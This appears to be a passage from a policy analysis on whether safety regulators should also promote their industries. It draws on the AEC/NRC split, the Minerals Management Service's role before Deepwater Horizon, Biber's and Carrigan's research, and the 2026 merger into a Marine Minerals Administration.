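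The NRC's early record was poor. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC had concentrated on licensing plants at the expense of wider safety questions, and that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived. The NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, which makes this less surprising. The NRC tightened its requirements after the accident, and no American nuclear power plant has since had one as serious. The shock of the accident helped, and the split may have too, but nobody can separate the two effects. The split also did not permanently keep the industry's interests out of the regulator's instructions. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

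### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to fix the way the government collected oil and gas royalties. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a Harvard dissertation on regulators with several jobs, recounts that two older agencies had shared responsibility for oil and gas on federal land and at sea. Weak royalty collection and theft by oil companies were costing the government several hundred million dollars a year. The new agency leased offshore areas to companies, policed safety on their rigs, and collected the government's share of the proceeds from both land and sea.

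The Minerals Management Service (MMS) paid out about $23 billion in the 2008 budget year, mostly to the federal government. In some years only the tax authority collected more, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Common Dreams (2010). Safety work had far fewer resources, with about 55 inspectors covering roughly 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf, killing 11 workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Investigations before and after the disaster found several kinds of failure at MMS:

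- The national commission on the disaster concluded that MMS had always had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". It also lacked money, technical expertise and adequate rules, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around*.
- The commission's staff criticised inspectors' outdated training and their closeness to the industry, as reported in Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).
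- The Interior Department's inspector general found that employees in one Louisiana office had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from offshore companies. Most of the inspectors there had worked for oil companies, and some had known the companies' staff all their lives.
- In a separate revenue programme, the inspector general found gifts, undeclared outside work and sexual relationships with industry contacts.

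Honigsberg (2011) adds in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* that MMS broke its own rules when issuing drilling permits, granted hundreds of exemptions, and let companies draft regulations that suited them.

Within a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS. Within the Interior Department, one new office would collect revenue, one bureau would lease offshore areas and another would enforce safety. William Reilly, who co-chaired the national commission, doubted this was enough because one department would still both collect the revenue and enforce the safety rules, according to Government Executive's *Reorganization of Minerals Management Service raises doubts* (2010).

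### Why the measurable goal tends to win

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, published a year before the disaster, explains how an agency can neglect safety even if nobody in it is corrupt. Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, draws on economists' work about employees with several tasks. Applied to offshore oil, the argument has four steps:

1. The goals conflict. A longer safety review delays drilling, so more effort on safety makes it harder to increase production.
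2. One goal is easier to measure. Anyone can count leases, barrels and dollars, but a year without a disaster may be the result of good inspections or of luck.
3. Congress and the president reward the results they can see, through budgets, new powers and gentler hearings.
4. The agency puts its effort into the goal that earns rewards, and safety suffers.

This can happen even if officials want exactly what Congress wants and no company has captured them. Banning gifts to inspectors would therefore not solve the problem.

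An agency could resolve the conflict between promoting an industry and keeping it safe by finding a better way to measure safety. Biber uses the US Forest Service, which must both supply timber and protect the land, to show why agencies often don't. They tend to recruit people who believe in the main mission, and those people see little reason to develop measurements that might slow it.

The argument assumes that the two goals conflict and that the industry's goal is easier to measure. If the goals help each other, an agency will do better on both by pursuing them together. Safety can also be the easier goal to measure. Biber mentions the American drug regulator, which must approve useful drugs quickly and keep unsafe ones off the market. Deaths from an approved drug are often easier to trace than deaths among patients still waiting for one, so the same logic could make that regulator too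 cautious.

### A comparison of 144 agencies

Carrigan tested whether regulators that also have other jobs perform worse. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office rated almost every federal programme, partly on how far it had met its goals. Carrigan combined these results scores for 1,062 programmes into one score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies. An agency counted as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

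| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about nine points lower than the other two groups combined. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Carrigan then used a regression to hold agencies' funding and political leanings constant, and mixed agencies still scored 9.5 points lower, a gap equal to about a fifth of the average mixed agency's score. The estimate was the same when he compared agencies within the same department.

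The results so far support a narrow remit, but they don't show that regulators neglect safety for the sake of their other work. If that were happening, mixed agencies' regulatory programmes should score worse than their other programmes, but these agencies averaged 49.0 on regulation and 48.2 on everything else.

Staff confusion about goals explained only a small part of the gap. In federal surveys, 29 percent of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent elsewhere. Taking this into account reduced the gap by 14 percent. Carrigan suspects much of the rest comes from the difficulty of coordinating different kinds of work. If so, splitting an agency could make matters worse, because the work would still need coordinating.

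The study has several limits. Its ratings measured whether programmes met their goals, and a safety programme can meet its inspection target while missing dangers. Equal scores therefore don't prove that safety and other work fared equally well. "Mixed" also covers agencies that combine regulation with research, grants or public services, so the study does not isolate the effect of promotion. The budget office gave higher scores to agencies with more conservative leanings, although Carrigan adjusted for that. Governments may also give several jobs to agencies whose work would be hard under any arrangement.

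Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse. This is a reason to hesitate before adding even harmless tasks to a safety agency.

### Carrigan's account of the offshore agency

Carrigan doubts that collecting revenue made MMS lax about safety. The agency's revenue and safety staff hardly worked together. In 2008, 74 percent of its business specialists were in Colorado, while 69 percent of its engineers and investigators were in Louisiana. Between 1983 and 2009, the safety and leasing side tended to lose money when the revenue side gained it, so they looked more like rivals than partners. Before 2010, Congress also criticised revenue collection much more harshly than offshore safety, which would be odd if the agency was sacrificing safety to collect revenue well.

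By contrast, MMS deliberately kept leasing and safety in one division. Before 1982 the two older agencies had split the offshore work, and a congressional committee blamed the split for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". The new division could use one environmental study to decide where to allow drilling and what precautions to require. Carrigan accepts that combining the two functions made it possible for development to override safety, but he thinks MMS favoured development mainly because politicians and the public wanted more oil and gas.

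His argument about revenue is convincing for ordinary inspectors, but less so for the senior officials who oversaw both groups. On leasing, his explanation and Biber's are compatible, because political demand for oil is one of the rewards Biber describes, and an agency responsible for leasing is directly exposed to it. A separate safety bureau would have had no leasing targets, but it would still have reported to a secretary who had them.

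The gifts in Louisiana point to another cause of leniency. Inspectors who grew up with the people they inspect may be lenient whether or not their agency also promotes the industry. Splitting the agency or protecting its budget would not change that.

### The case for combining the tasks

Shared expertise is the most practical reason to keep promotion and safety in one agency. People who assess an oil field know what could go wrong when a company drills there, and a small country may not have enough specialists for two agencies.

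A combined agency may also have better information. Carrigan gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which both sets interest rates and supervises large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, its defenders told Congress that contact with banks gave it data for setting rates and helped it judge which banks to lend to in an emergency. Opponents replied that it had failed to stop several large banks from collapsing, and might go easy on banks to hide its own mistakes. Congress left the Federal Reserve in charge of supervision.

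The third reason is that one agency can weigh costs and benefits together. A regulator responsible only for safety takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for electricity or oil, so it may demand precautions that cost more than they are worth. This argument assumes that the agency counts both sides fairly, but Biber's analysis suggests that it will undercount whichever is harder to measure.

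The Interior Department made similar arguments in July 2026, when Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. In the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department cites duplicate managers and computer systems and promises to make better use of experts. The two bureaus already shared offices in several cities, and the department was carrying out more than 12,000 inspections a year on nearly 1,300 offshore structures. In *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department promises that existing safety requirements will stay in force.

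The order attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to failures by companies, not to how MMS was organised. But the national commission blamed both the industry and the government, and an agency's job is to catch companies' failures. The order also gives no estimate of the savings. It lists the administration's "energy dominance" policy among the merger's aims, which suggests that the merged agency will give production a lot of weight.

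Revenue collection stays separate to avoid a conflict of interest, but on Carrigan's evidence that conflict was less serious than the one between leasing and safety. The merger restores the link between leasing and safety, where both the danger and the possible gains from coordination are greatest.

People who investigated offshore regulation after the disaster warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Leading Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). It is too early to tell whether the merger will weaken oversight. The new agency's director has until July 2027 to report on its safety and inspection programme.

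### Promotion, sandboxes and public education

The AEC and MMS looked more successful when their industries grew. Few of the other tasks a government might add to a safety agency would tie its apparent success to industry growth as closely, so the historical evidence applies to some of those tasks more than others.

The conflict between promotion and safety is most direct when an agency awards subsidies or leases, or campaigns to attract companies. Such an agency can claim new plants or investment as its own achievement, and an unfavourable safety finding puts that achievement at risk.

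A regulatory sandbox promotes an industry, but it also helps the agency with safety, because supervised tests can reveal faults before a product reaches the public. MMS still shows the danger of letting inspectors get too close to companies and of judging an agency by output that is easy to count. Officials have a reason to let weak products through if ministers judge a sandbox by how many it launches. Also counting the faults it found and the tests it stopped makes this conflict much smaller.

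Teaching people about a technology's dangers or how to complain does not depend on the industry's growth, so the two cases provide very little evidence about it. Its main drawback is the staff time it takes, which makes Carrigan's finding about agencies with many programmes relevant. A campaign to persuade people to use the technology is promotion, even if the agency calls it education.

### Remedies short of separation

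A government that wants to keep both tasks in one agency can put them in separate divisions. The AEC gave its regulatory staff their own director in 1961, and in 1973 it took safety research away from the people developing reactors. The same commissioners still oversaw both sides, and Congress split the agency in 1974. At MMS, the revenue staff worked in Colorado and the offshore safety staff in Louisiana, which kept the two tasks apart but also slowed the exchange of information. When companies corrected their production figures, for example, offshore staff did not tell the people who checked payments.

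Separate budgets stop managers from taking safety money for something else. After the financial crisis, Congress partly did this by creating a consumer protection bureau inside the Federal Reserve with its own head, a single mission and a guaranteed source of money. Congress also let the offshore division of MMS keep part of the rent companies paid on leases that were not yet producing, which helped end years of cuts. Money from industry can compromise a regulator, but Congress fixed the amount in advance, so the division could not raise its own budget by approving more leases. However, a safety director with a protected budget can still be overruled.

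Parliament can also rank the duties in law. American law requires the National Park Service to provide for visitors' enjoyment in ways that leave the parks unimpaired, and allows recreation in wildlife refuges only if it is compatible with conservation. Biber points out that the agency must still decide how much tourism is too much. A ranking is therefore most useful against extreme decisions, which a court can recognise, and less useful against many small concessions. A ranking would have given an MMS engineer a legal argument for delaying a well, but not the time or staff to examine the well.

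Biber's other remedy is to bring in a second agency. It can comment on the first agency's decisions, which adds little burden but is easy to ignore, or it can have the power to block them. Under the Endangered Species Act, other federal agencies must consult the wildlife service about projects that could drive a species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce the rules. This stronger role protects the neglected goal better but brings delays and lawsuits. For a ministry that promotes an industry, giving an outside safety body a veto would come close to fully separating promotion from safety.

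How long these arrangements last also depends on who can undo them. POGO (2012), an American watchdog group, supported the break-up of MMS but wanted Congress to confirm it in law. Salazar had divided the agency by order, and Burgum used another order to reunite leasing and safety less than 15 years after the split. Congress divided the AEC by statute, and that division has lasted more than 50 years.
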